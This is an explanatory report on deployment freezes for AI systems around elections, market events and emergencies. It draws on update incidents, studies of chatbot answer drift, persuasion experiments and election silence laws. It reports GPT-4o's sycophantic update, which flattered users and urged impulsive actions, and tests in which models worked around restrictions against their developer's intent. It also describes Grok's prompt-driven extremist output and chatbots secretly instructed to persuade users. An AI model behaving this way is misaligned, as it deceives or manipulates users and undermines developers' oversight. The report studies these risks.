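# Should AI developers freeze deployments before elections, market events and emergencies?

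## What a deployment freeze is and which events might call for one

A *deployment freeze* is a set period in which an AI developer makes no changes, or only listed kinds of changes, to a system the public is using. The *freeze window* is the span of dates and hours it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put new models into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini several times a year, and between launches they adjust the instructions, filters and search tools around those models. An election is the clearest example of when a developer might want a freeze. Suppose a new model has passed its tests and is ready on the Friday before a Tuesday vote. The developer has to choose between switching a billion users to it that afternoon and keeping the old model until the polls close.

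Two of the big model switches of autumn 2026 happened more than a week away from the US midterm elections of 3 November. OpenAI moved ChatGPT's paying users to GPT-6 on 7 October, a little under four weeks before the vote, and began moving everyone else the next day (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT*). Google brought Gemini 4 Hydrogen to its search engine worldwide on 12 November, nine days after the vote (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). The dates alone don't show whether either company considered the election.

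OpenAI has, however, had an incident that closely matched the Friday timetable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The fault was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI patched the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's message). On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Canada held a federal election that Monday. It is not known whether the update affected any votes. If the election had been on Tuesday, the rollback would probably still have been under way when the polls opened.

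A deployment freeze differs from a pause in training or research, which halts work on future models but doesn't affect the version the public already uses. During a freeze, the laboratory can keep training models as long as it releases nothing new to users. A freeze also ends on a set date regardless of test results, unlike a safety delay, such as those that held back some models in 2026, which lasts until the model passes a test.

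The April update shows why that difference matters. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A delay based on the tests OpenAI then had would have let the update through. A freeze would have stopped it even if no one knew what was wrong with it, but would also have stopped a harmless update.

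### What can change under one name

A freeze has to cover the whole *deployed system*, which is the model and everything else that shapes an answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to this system by layer. The model layer is the model itself. The system layer is the prompts, filters, search, tools and routing around it. At the surface layer, a chatbot and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model) can differ even when both carry the same label. A *silent update* is a change at any of these layers that affects users' answers and that the developer does not publicly disclose with a version and a date.

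A developer can change a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds, without changing the model's name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025. Customers who call a model through an API can often ask for a *snapshot*, one fixed and dated version, but many use an *alias*, a general name that the developer can point at a newer snapshot at any time. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

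The system prompt is easier to change, and a few lines can be enough to alter a model's behaviour. On 14 May 2025 somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made what xAI called an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. For some hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Well-meant edits can go wrong too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a length limit that the company added to the prompt of its coding product on 16 April 2026, after weeks of internal testing had found no problems. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after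 adding it.

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Microsoft's Azure cloud service sells OpenAI's GPT-5 models with a content filter on by default. OpenAI's own API lacks that filter, so a model with the same name behaves differently depending on where the customer buys it. A developer that tightened such a filter just before an election could turn answers into refusals without changing the model, and users might not learn why. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported a study in which Google gave no AI summary for some searches, most often those about political figures and sensitive political topics. Users could not tell from the on-screen notice whether Google had chosen to withhold the summary or had failed to produce one.

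For search, the clearest example comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries handled voters' questions. Partway through the test, around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing its written summaries on election questions with bare lists of links. Answers that had averaged 224.5 words often shrank to nine, while the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. But 55.6% of the earlier summaries had mentioned the state's official election website, and none of the lists did.

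Routing decides which servers, or which model, will handle a request. In August 2025 an error at Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs, which lowered the quality of the answers. Then, on 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, without intending to affect the model's answers. Two days later, in the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

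New features change what a system can do in response to a request. On 25 August 2026, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI gave ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, the ability to act on some websites that require a login. After such an update, a user who asks for help with an online form might get a completed form instead of the explanation they would have got the day before.

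A freeze on weights alone would have stopped the GPT-4o update and DeepSeek's new versions, but not the prompt edits at xAI and Anthropic or the routing change. The public also can't rely on the displayed model name to tell whether a model has changed. Among the developers Abraham and Bucknall checked, seven run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using.

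### Events with a date, and events without one

The law sets the dates of some events years ahead. US federal elections fall on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November of even-numbered years, so a developer can already plan its releases around the 2032 vote. Governments elsewhere sometimes call early elections, which cuts the notice to weeks. Many Americans vote early or by post, so a wrong answer about voting can cause harm well before election day, and a freeze that began on the Friday before would be too late for those voters.

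In financial markets, central banks publish the dates of their interest-rate decisions, and the firms that run share indexes announce in advance when they will add or drop a company. The sensitive period around these events can last only hours or even minutes. The dates of large stock-market listings are less certain and can slip until shortly before trading starts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, reported on 30 October that Anthropic, an AI developer, had filed to sell shares to the public, with a net loss of $80.7 billion and revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. This listing would be an awkward case because investors could ask Claude about shares in the company that makes Claude and decides when it changes.

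Storms, attacks and bank runs have no set date, so a developer cannot schedule a freeze for them and can only decide beforehand what would trigger one. Forecasters may see a hurricane coming for days, but a bank run can be over before most depositors have heard of it. An emergency is also when people most need fresh information, such as which roads are open or which bank branches are paying out, so freezing everything would be perverse. If a freeze makes sense in an emergency at all, it would have to let in new facts through search while keeping the model, its instructions and its filters unchanged.

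### What can be undone

In all of these events, some of the harm is hard to reverse. The difficulty varies widely with what remedy exists and how quickly it arrives.

A wrong answer is the mildest case because the developer can correct it, but the correction reaches only the people who ask again. Fortune (2024) reported that on election day 2024 Google was still promising to fix a "where to vote" panel that appeared when people searched for Kamala Harris. The cause was innocent, since Harris is also the name of a county in Texas, and the panel also appeared for Vance, another county name. Google added that very few people look for polling places that way. Still, a fix that afternoon would not have helped someone who had searched in the morning and drawn the wrong conclusion.

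Trades are harder to correct. An exchange can sometimes cancel a trade if the price was clearly wrong and someone reports it quickly enough. But if a chatbot misreports an interest rate decision and an investor panics and sells at a genuine market price, the investor would usually have no grounds for cancelling the trade.

Someone who misses an election because a chatbot gave the wrong closing time for the polls cannot vote the next day. The only remedy is to rerun the whole election, which courts very rarely order.

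Romanians had to wait until May 2025 to vote again after the country's Constitutional Court annulled their presidential election in December 2024. The court annulled it after the first round, two days before the planned runoff. Its decision was not based on an AI developer's update. According to the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards*, the case drew wider attention because the court had acted on its own initiative and the dispute concerned digital technologies in the campaign and the influence of another state. The Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, then issued its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), which set out when a court may cancel election results.

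A court should annul a vote only if the election's integrity has been damaged beyond repair and annulment would do less harm than accepting a flawed result, according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*. JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) quotes the general rule that voters "must trust that their vote is final". The Venice Commission warned that exceptions could create mistrust of the courts and lower turnout at repeat elections.

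A faulty chatbot is unlikely to meet that standard. *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026) cites a poll in which 8% of American adults, or roughly 20 million people, said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of those users, 71% were checking claims about candidates they had heard or read. If a bad update misled one in a hundred users over the final weekend, about 200,000 people across fifty states would go into the election with a false belief. Nobody could say afterwards how many had voted differently or stayed at home because of it. A court would have very little evidence to act on, so elections have to rely mostly on preventing such errors, where other areas can rely on remedies.

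### Two ways to be wrong

That argument favours a freeze only if the changes it blocks are mostly bad ones. A developer can make two errors here: it can ship a bad change, or it can withhold a good one. The GPT-4o update was a bad change that shipped. (The repair consisted of changes as well, first to the prompt and then to the weights, so a freeze with no exceptions would have protected a bad update that slipped in just before the window opened.)

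A freeze can also keep faults in place. In the last week of October 2026, when people asked Google's AI Mode, the chatbot inside its search engine, who had won the 2020 presidential election, it pointed them to official reports without naming the winner. Novak reported the day before the vote that Google blamed a "technical gap" in the way its systems check election answers against news reports and historical records. Google said the same gap affected the 2022 Senate races and that it was working on a fix. A strict freeze would have forbidden that fix and preserved less conspicuous faults too. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), published on 26 October, reported findings from 151,872 answers by seven AI products to common voter questions. If a developer had frozen everything that morning, any errors its own product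 was making would have lasted until election day, except where newer search results happened to correct them.

A developer often cannot tell whether freezing a release or shipping it would be the mistake, because the same release can contain both improvements and regressions. Before the October switch to GPT-6, the models' safety results were mixed in this way. OpenAI tested whether its models would work around a restriction, against its intent, to finish a task. The version for paying users did so in 28% of cases, down from 34% for its predecessor, and the version for free users in 15.9%, down from 27%, according to 杨 (2026), in *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级*. On some other safety tests, the new models did worse than the old ones. A freeze starting in early October would have kept both the improvements and the regressions from ChatGPT's users until after the vote.

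## How updates have changed AI systems' answers, including during an election season

Researchers can tell whether an update has changed a system's answers only if someone asked it the same questions beforehand. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) collected such answers during the US presidential race for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, querying 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", which made 12,606 queries. They also asked 32 control questions from standard tests of maths, medicine and general knowledge. The study collected over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

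During a campaign, a model's answers can change because the developer altered the model or because there was news. To help separate these causes, Cen and colleagues included eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that had no internet access, so a new poll or televised debate could not affect their answers. The other four models could search the web. For 158 of the questions, such as those about a candidate's voting record before 2024, the answer should have stayed the same throughout the campaign. The other 415 were about things that could change, such as who would win. If a model without internet access starts describing Joe Biden's old voting record differently, the news can't be the reason. The researchers also set the "temperature" of the models without internet access, which controls the randomness of their word choice, to zero.

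To compare millions of free-text answers, they then used a small language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they averaged a model's embeddings over the whole period and measured the cosine distance between each day's answer and that average. This distance is 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), where u is the day's embedding and v is the average. It is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If the answers change on one day and stay changed, the plotted distance usually jumps to a new level. The size of the jump means little in itself, because a change in wording can cause one as well as a change in substance.

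### Three steps in one autumn

The plots showed gradual drift and sudden steps, most visibly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. The October step occurred because OpenAI switched the GPT-4o alias, which the researchers were calling, from a May snapshot to an August one on 2 or 3 October, a little under five weeks before the election. Among the models without internet access, only GPT-4o's answers jumped.

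The sudden changes in September have no known cause. The one on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in answers to prediction and exit-poll questions but absent from answers about how the election works. Cen and colleagues suggest developers may sometimes adjust their safeguards after a debate or a scandal, but they could not trace any of the changes to such a decision.

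In this case, the cause may lie outside the models, perhaps even in the study's own software. Otherwise, two rival companies would have had to change several models on the same day. The study also used dated snapshots of two of the Claude models, and a snapshot's weights are supposed to stay fixed. The version of Perplexity's search model used in the study did change on 3 September, although Cen and colleagues draw no link between the two events.

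The differences in the text were small. Before 3 September, when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how men and women would vote, a typical answer was that nobody could predict this accurately and that Kamala Harris was not the Democratic nominee. After that date, a typical answer opened with an apology and added that the nominees were "not confirmed". Both answers were out of date by then, since the Democrats had nominated Harris in August.

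The change on 24 September affected the substance of answers slightly more. In a prediction of Harris's exit-poll ratings, a remark about the challenges she faced in public perception replaced one about her "net unfavorable rating". A day later, an answer about income groups gained a sentence saying that poorer voters may lean Democratic. Cen and colleagues judged that such shifts were often mild but persisted across questions.

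Some of the changes were noise. Even at zero temperature, answers varied from day to day, Gemini's most of all, and the researchers could not explain why. To save money, they limited every answer to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. This probably created a false shift in the results in mid-October, when more answers from their search-equipped GPT-4o were cut off before reaching the point. Because they used the API, they also would not have detected changes to ChatGPT's own prompt or filters.

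### Tracking since 2024

Those models are now two years old, but newer ones have shifted as well. *Changing Tunes* (2026), by Nogueira and colleagues, tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 questions on 12 political topics over 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and they became more hedged. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had moved noticeably with the politics of Washington. But a quiz that places a chatbot on a partisan scale could easily miss a small drift in how it explains an issue such as tariffs.

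Some changes are so brief that an occasional audit would miss them. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe AI Watchman, a project that queries models on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion than usual. A week later the refusal rate was back to normal. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel had risen similarly a month earlier. Metaxa and Engler say the timing doesn't prove a link with events, or that OpenAI made either change deliberately.

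*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the 2024 study for the 2026 midterms. Vasilyev used the chat windows that ordinary users see. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October, he asked chatbots from Mistral (a French developer), Google and Anthropic to score 40 actions by recent presidents, from −5 to +5, for their long-term effect on the United States. The chatbots also scored 15 hypothetical reforms. He did not test ChatGPT.

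Most of the judgements held steady. When Vasilyev put the same action to two chatbots on the same day, they disagreed about whether it was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. Waiting a month usually changed a chatbot's scores less than switching to another company's chatbot did. But he also found three occasions when the service behind a name had changed:

| Chatbot | When (2026) | What changed in the answers | What a user could see |
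|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September, lasting | Average size of scores for presidents' actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50; confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | A renamed privacy mode, then a missing "Think" option |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Comments about 16% longer; reforms rated as having smaller effects | Nothing, unless the user asked the model for its knowledge cutoff |
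| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Share of actions scored zero rose from at most 2.5% to 8% or 14%, depending on the effort setting | Nothing |

The Opus 5 episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev stayed on Opus 5, and its answers returned to their usual level. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and he does not know what caused the episode. This is a problem for a freeze, because a user who deliberately kept to one named model still got a system that varied. A promise to leave Opus 5 in place until after the vote would not have prevented the episode, even though Anthropic would have kept it.

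These tests deliberately used fresh chats with no history, but real users have one. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) had 160 Americans ask the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts during the last four days of the midterm campaign. Each person asked both with and without the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a vote outright.

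In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) found that a two-sentence memory about a user can affect which articles a model cites. He gave six models fixed search results and varied only what they "remembered" about the user. A memory describing someone who distrusted the mainstream media and suspected problems with the integrity of the midterms raised the share of answers citing articles that contained misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points. A deployment freeze could prevent changes to the memory feature's design, but memories would keep accumulating. Hagar took most of his articles from the LLM Election Observatory, a project that was recording chatbots' answers about the midterms. Its records may yet show whether any of those answers changed in the final weeks before the election.

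Answers can also improve over a season. When States United tested voting questions in late 2025, it found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from Google's AI. By early 2026, both figures were zero. Google's result is harder to interpret because it had begun replacing written summaries with lists of links, which leave less room for error. Still, a developer that had frozen its system in late 2025 would have kept those errors.

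### The weekend ChatGPT agreed with everyone

OpenAI said the effects of its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 included urging impulsive actions. The company had already made several large changes to the model under the same name. The programmer Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI traced the fault to giving too much weight in training to immediate feedback from users, who can click a thumbs-up on ChatGPT answers they like. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the training rewarded agreement. This also helps explain why the A/B test looked good. A test of whether users like the new version will have trouble detecting that it agrees with them too much, so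 the expert testers' unease was better evidence.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the fault, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day. The faulty version was therefore in use over the last weekend of Canada's election campaign. For at least part of polling day, Monday 28 April, many Canadians would have been using it with only Sunday night's patch to the prompt in place.

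Nobody has shown that the update changed a vote. It was unlikely to favour one party, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes Liberals and Conservatives in opposite directions. The more plausible harm is that it agreed with people who already suspected that the election was rigged or that voting was pointless.

### Altered instructions at Grok

An instruction in a system prompt can influence every user in the same direction, as two incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025. In May, an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide", even in a conversation about sinus treatments. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed instructions it had added outside the language model itself, which were in force for about 16 hours. They included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who were "politically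 correct".

Both changes were easy to spot because the results were so strange. The Opus 5 episode lasted longer than either and was discovered only because one researcher was scoring the answers every day. An instruction to put one candidate's arguments first, or to mention one party's scandals slightly more often, would probably also take longer to notice than a chatbot praising Hitler.

### How far a chatbot can move a voter

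*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

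*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Extra training after the main training run made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. This matters for a freeze because a developer can make both kinds of change without launching a new model. Metaxa and Engler point out that the same methods made the models less accurate.

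The participants in these experiments had agreed to have a political conversation, and the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. Ordinary users mostly ask about recipes, spreadsheets and personal worries. To measure the effect of this difference, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

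The participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random. From 5 August to 28 September 2026, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a chat about jobs. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

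Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that extended down to zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey item, a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The hidden campaign shifted support for the payment by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

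The hidden arguments had only a weak effect, largely because relevant topics rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave all users an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, but 40% of the group still reached the end of the study without seeing a mention. Only 0.74% of chats on the platform were about the midterms.

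This is somewhat reassuring about a chatbot that becomes slightly slanted for a few days. The researchers picked basic income because few people have firm views on it, and voters' feelings about a Senate candidate are probably harder to shift. But the study ended five weeks before the vote, and more people bring up the election themselves in the last days of a campaign, which gives a slanted chatbot more chances to influence them. Some of the effect can also last. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it positively. This moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If a developer fixed a slanted chatbot in mid-October, the slant could still have some effect on voters' opinions on election day.

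### From answers to votes

Survey estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. As a rough calculation, suppose that 8% of voters use a chatbot this way and that a changed system moves support among them by 1 point, all in the same direction. The overall result would shift by 0.08 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. If each of them had the open conversation instead, and support among them moved by 21 points, the result would shift by about 1.7 points. With 40% of voters, the two shifts would be 0.4 and 8.4 points. An accidental fault would have an effect near the low end, because the high figures would require a chatbot that openly campaigned for one side with every one of these users, which people would notice.

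That calculation covers only persuasion. A wrong ballot deadline, like those Grok gave in 2024, can do harm without changing anyone's political views. One answer is enough if the voter believes it, and the experiments on persuasion don't measure how often that happens.

None of these studies measured whether changed answers affected voting. Cen and colleagues and Vasilyev recorded what chatbots answered but not who read it, and the experiments measured opinions and intentions. This gap is very hard to fill afterwards because, as Metaxa and Engler note, researchers cannot recover what a chatbot would have answered last month to a question that nobody asked it then, and the developers hold the logs of what users did ask.

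A developer could come closer than anyone outside the company to measuring an update's effect on turnout. Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. If a company chose those users at random shortly before an election, it could match them to state voter files, which record who voted but not for whom, and see whether the update had lowered turnout. The result would be useful, but the company would be experimenting on people's voting without their consent and using their chat accounts to look up whether they had voted.

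## Election laws that ban late campaigning and late changes to voting

Lawmakers wrote rules for the last days before a vote long before anyone could measure how late messages affected the result. Some of these rules limit speech, such as those that create an *election silence period*, the hours or days around a vote when the law bans campaigning or certain publications. Others stop officials or courts from changing how the election works, for instance by removing names from the voter roll or updating the software in voting machines. An AI system resembles what both kinds of rule cover, because it gives voters information and is also software that its owner can change while they are relying on it.

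### Silence before the vote

Bulgaria has had a silence period since 1991. According to Fakti's *Today is a day for reflection, election campaigning is prohibited* (2026), published on the eve of the April 2026 election, the rules ban campaigning on election day and in the 24 hours before it, and ban opinion polls until voting ends.

France's silence also covers the day before the vote. For the municipal elections of Sunday 15 March 2026, it began at midnight between Friday and Saturday, according to La Vie communale's *La propagande électorale*. From then on, nobody could distribute leaflets, send campaign messages electronically, phone voters in bulk or hold an election meeting. The ban on opinion polls starts at the same time, as Banque des Territoires (2019), a state-owned lender to local authorities, noted before the previous municipal elections. A narrower restriction began on 1 September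 2019, more than six months before that vote, and stopped municipalities from running publicity campaigns about their own achievements.

Even the hour at which a campaign ban starts has caused confusion. One article of the French electoral code ended the campaign on the eve of the vote "at midnight", while another banned leaflets from the eve "at zero hours". Read literally, those times are 24 hours apart, and a member of parliament asked the interior minister whether candidates could campaign on the Saturday. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the minister explained that before a reform in April 2011, candidates could hand out leaflets until polling day but had to stop sending electronic messages a day earlier.

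French law treats new campaign material differently from material already published. The ban on electronic campaign messages applies to websites, but candidates can leave an existing site up on polling day, according to another ministerial answer from the Assemblée nationale, which cites a 2002 ruling by France's highest administrative court. A separate rule forbids candidates from raising a new point of controversy so late that their opponents can't usefully respond.

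Britain stops only broadcasters from discussing the election, and only while people are voting. Ofcom's *Section six*, part of the UK media regulator's broadcasting code, requires discussion and analysis of election issues to finish when the polling stations open. Broadcasters also may not publish opinion poll results until voting ends. The Sunday Post's *What can the media report on election day* explains that these restrictions run from 7am to 10pm and that candidates may campaign throughout. The BBC can leave older programmes on its on-demand services. The code doesn't cover newspapers, which can tell readers how to vote on that morning's front page.

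Slovakia has a longer and stricter moratorium. Under the *Zákon o volebnej kampani* (2014), the country's campaign act, as it stood in spring 2022, the campaign ends 48 hours before the start of election day. From then until voting ends, nearly three days in total, broadcasters, publishers and news agencies may not publish information that favours or harms a party or candidate. A party that keeps campaigning faces a fine of €30,000 to €300,000, and a publisher or news agency that breaks the ban faces a fine of €1,000 to €10,000. The act exempts broadcasting over the internet.

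### A fake recording during Slovakia's moratorium

Slovaks voted for a new parliament on Saturday 30 September 2023, so the moratorium began at the start of Thursday 28 September. That day, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a prominent journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The conversation never happened. Somebody had faked the voices with AI and put them in a video with subtitles and still pictures of the two.

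Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the deepfake spread. According to its metadata, the file was created shortly after 10am. At 12:05pm Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it from a private account to his public Telegram channel, where more than 13,000 people saw it. At around 3pm Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts, where it got about 50,000 views.

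Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work on the video at 3:45pm. At about 4pm the police published a warning about fake videos and recordings made with AI. AFP published its finding that the conversation was not authentic shortly before 10pm, and Facebook flagged the video as false the same day. One of AFP's fact-checkers said it had more than 100,000 views in total.

It is less clear how much the moratorium hampered the reply. *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (Schneier, 2023) quoted a widely repeated account from WIRED that the post was difficult to debunk widely because media outlets and politicians were supposed to stay silent. But Šimečka and Denník N denounced the recording as fake, and the police and AFP responded within hours. The foreign ministry also protested publicly when, on the day the recording came out, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the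 United States of trying to fix the election for Progressive Slovakia. AFP took six hours to check the recording mainly because its fact-checker knew of no affordable, reliable tool for detecting AI-generated audio and had to consult outside experts, not because of the law.

The moratorium probably limited the audience for the denials more than the audience for the fake recording. It restrained the outlets best placed to correct the fake, because a television channel that led its evening news with Šimečka's response risked breaking the ban on information in a candidate's favour. The recording spread mainly through personal accounts, whose owners had no editor or lawyer to hold them back.

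Šimečka's party won 18% of the vote to 23% for Robert Fico's Smer, although exit polls had put Šimečka's party ahead. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said the recording had "swung" the election. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, consider that too simple. They agree that the timing amplified the recording, and they call the silence period a remnant of the era of legacy media. But they point out that many distrustful Fico supporters refused to talk to pollsters, so the exit polls probably understated his vote. Pro-Russian disinformation had also been circulating in Slovakia for more than a decade, and only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election.

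The recording confirmed a common fear, since 53% of Slovaks in a survey cited in CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* believed the election could be manipulated. Tomáš Valášek, Progressive Slovakia's vice-president, doubted that the fakes had lost his party votes, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The party's analysis suggested that it had been better at winning over undecided voters in the last days. A losing party has an incentive to blame a forgery, so his doubt is more persuasive, but nobody has measured how people who heard the recording voted.

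In December 2025 Slovakia's parliament raised the penalties by making it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to break the moratorium in connection with a foreign power. Critics warn that prosecutors could use the new offence against activists and organisations with foreign funding, according to VIA IURIS's *Constitutional Court to the Rescue*. Fifty-one members of parliament challenged the new offence in the Constitutional Court. In their petition, summarised in the court's *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2026), they point out that the state election commission had just asked for lower minimum fines because some breaches of the moratorium were negligible and had no real effect on the vote. The court agreed to hear the case but left the offence in force in the meantime.

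A mayoral election in the Slovak village of Štefanovce in March 2025 tested what counts as a serious breach. During the moratorium, the winning candidate had sent voters texts and Messenger messages asking for their support and inviting them to a light snack. He won by one vote. In *SMS messages and social media messages addressed to voters*, the Supreme Administrative Court found that he had broken the moratorium but let the result stand. The messages were general and contained no sudden information that his opponent could not answer. This is close to the French rule on late controversies, and it suggests that the main danger is a new claim made too late for a reply.

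### The right to answer back

In 1962 Alabama law banned all electioneering on election day. On 6 November that year, as Birmingham voted on whether to replace its city commission with a mayor and council, the Birmingham Post-Herald ran an editorial by its editor, James Mills, urging voters to approve the change. The authorities arrested him. Alabama's highest court defended the law as protection from "confusive last-minute charges and countercharges" that nobody had time to answer or check.

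In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court found a "fatal flaw" in that argument. Anyone could make an accusation up to the last minute of the day before the election, but the law made it a crime to respond on election day, the only time when a response could be effective. The Court based its ruling on the First Amendment's protection of the press and doubted that this practical argument was even relevant. For anyone designing a freeze, though, the practical flaw matters more than the constitutional basis. A ban that starts at a fixed hour gives an advantage to whoever acts just before it, and people who plan to deceive voters can time their actions accordingly.

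Justice Douglas added that the prosecution had already done damage. According to two newspaper associations, editorial comment on election day had disappeared in Alabama since November 1962. The ban had stopped every newspaper in the state from publishing such comment, even to correct a false claim.

In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), Canada's Supreme Court voted five to three to strike down a federal ban on publishing new opinion polls during the final three days of a campaign. The ban was meant to stop misleading polls from influencing voters before anyone had time to examine them. The majority accepted that voters had an interest in knowing when a poll was flawed. But the ban withheld good polls as well as bad ones, and the government had little evidence that late polls had misled many voters. Parliament could instead have required pollsters to publish their methods, which would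 have helped voters judge polls for themselves.

Parliament took up that suggestion in a 2000 act that required pollsters to disclose their methods and limited the ban on new polls to polling day. The court did, however, uphold a ban on election advertising on polling day in *Harper v. Canada* (2004), partly because there would be too little time to answer a misleading advertisement.

In 2019 Slovakia's parliament extended its ban on publishing polls before a vote from 14 days to 50, and the Constitutional Court suspended the extension that December, according to the official gazette, Zbierka zákonov (2021). By spring 2022 the ban lasted 48 hours.

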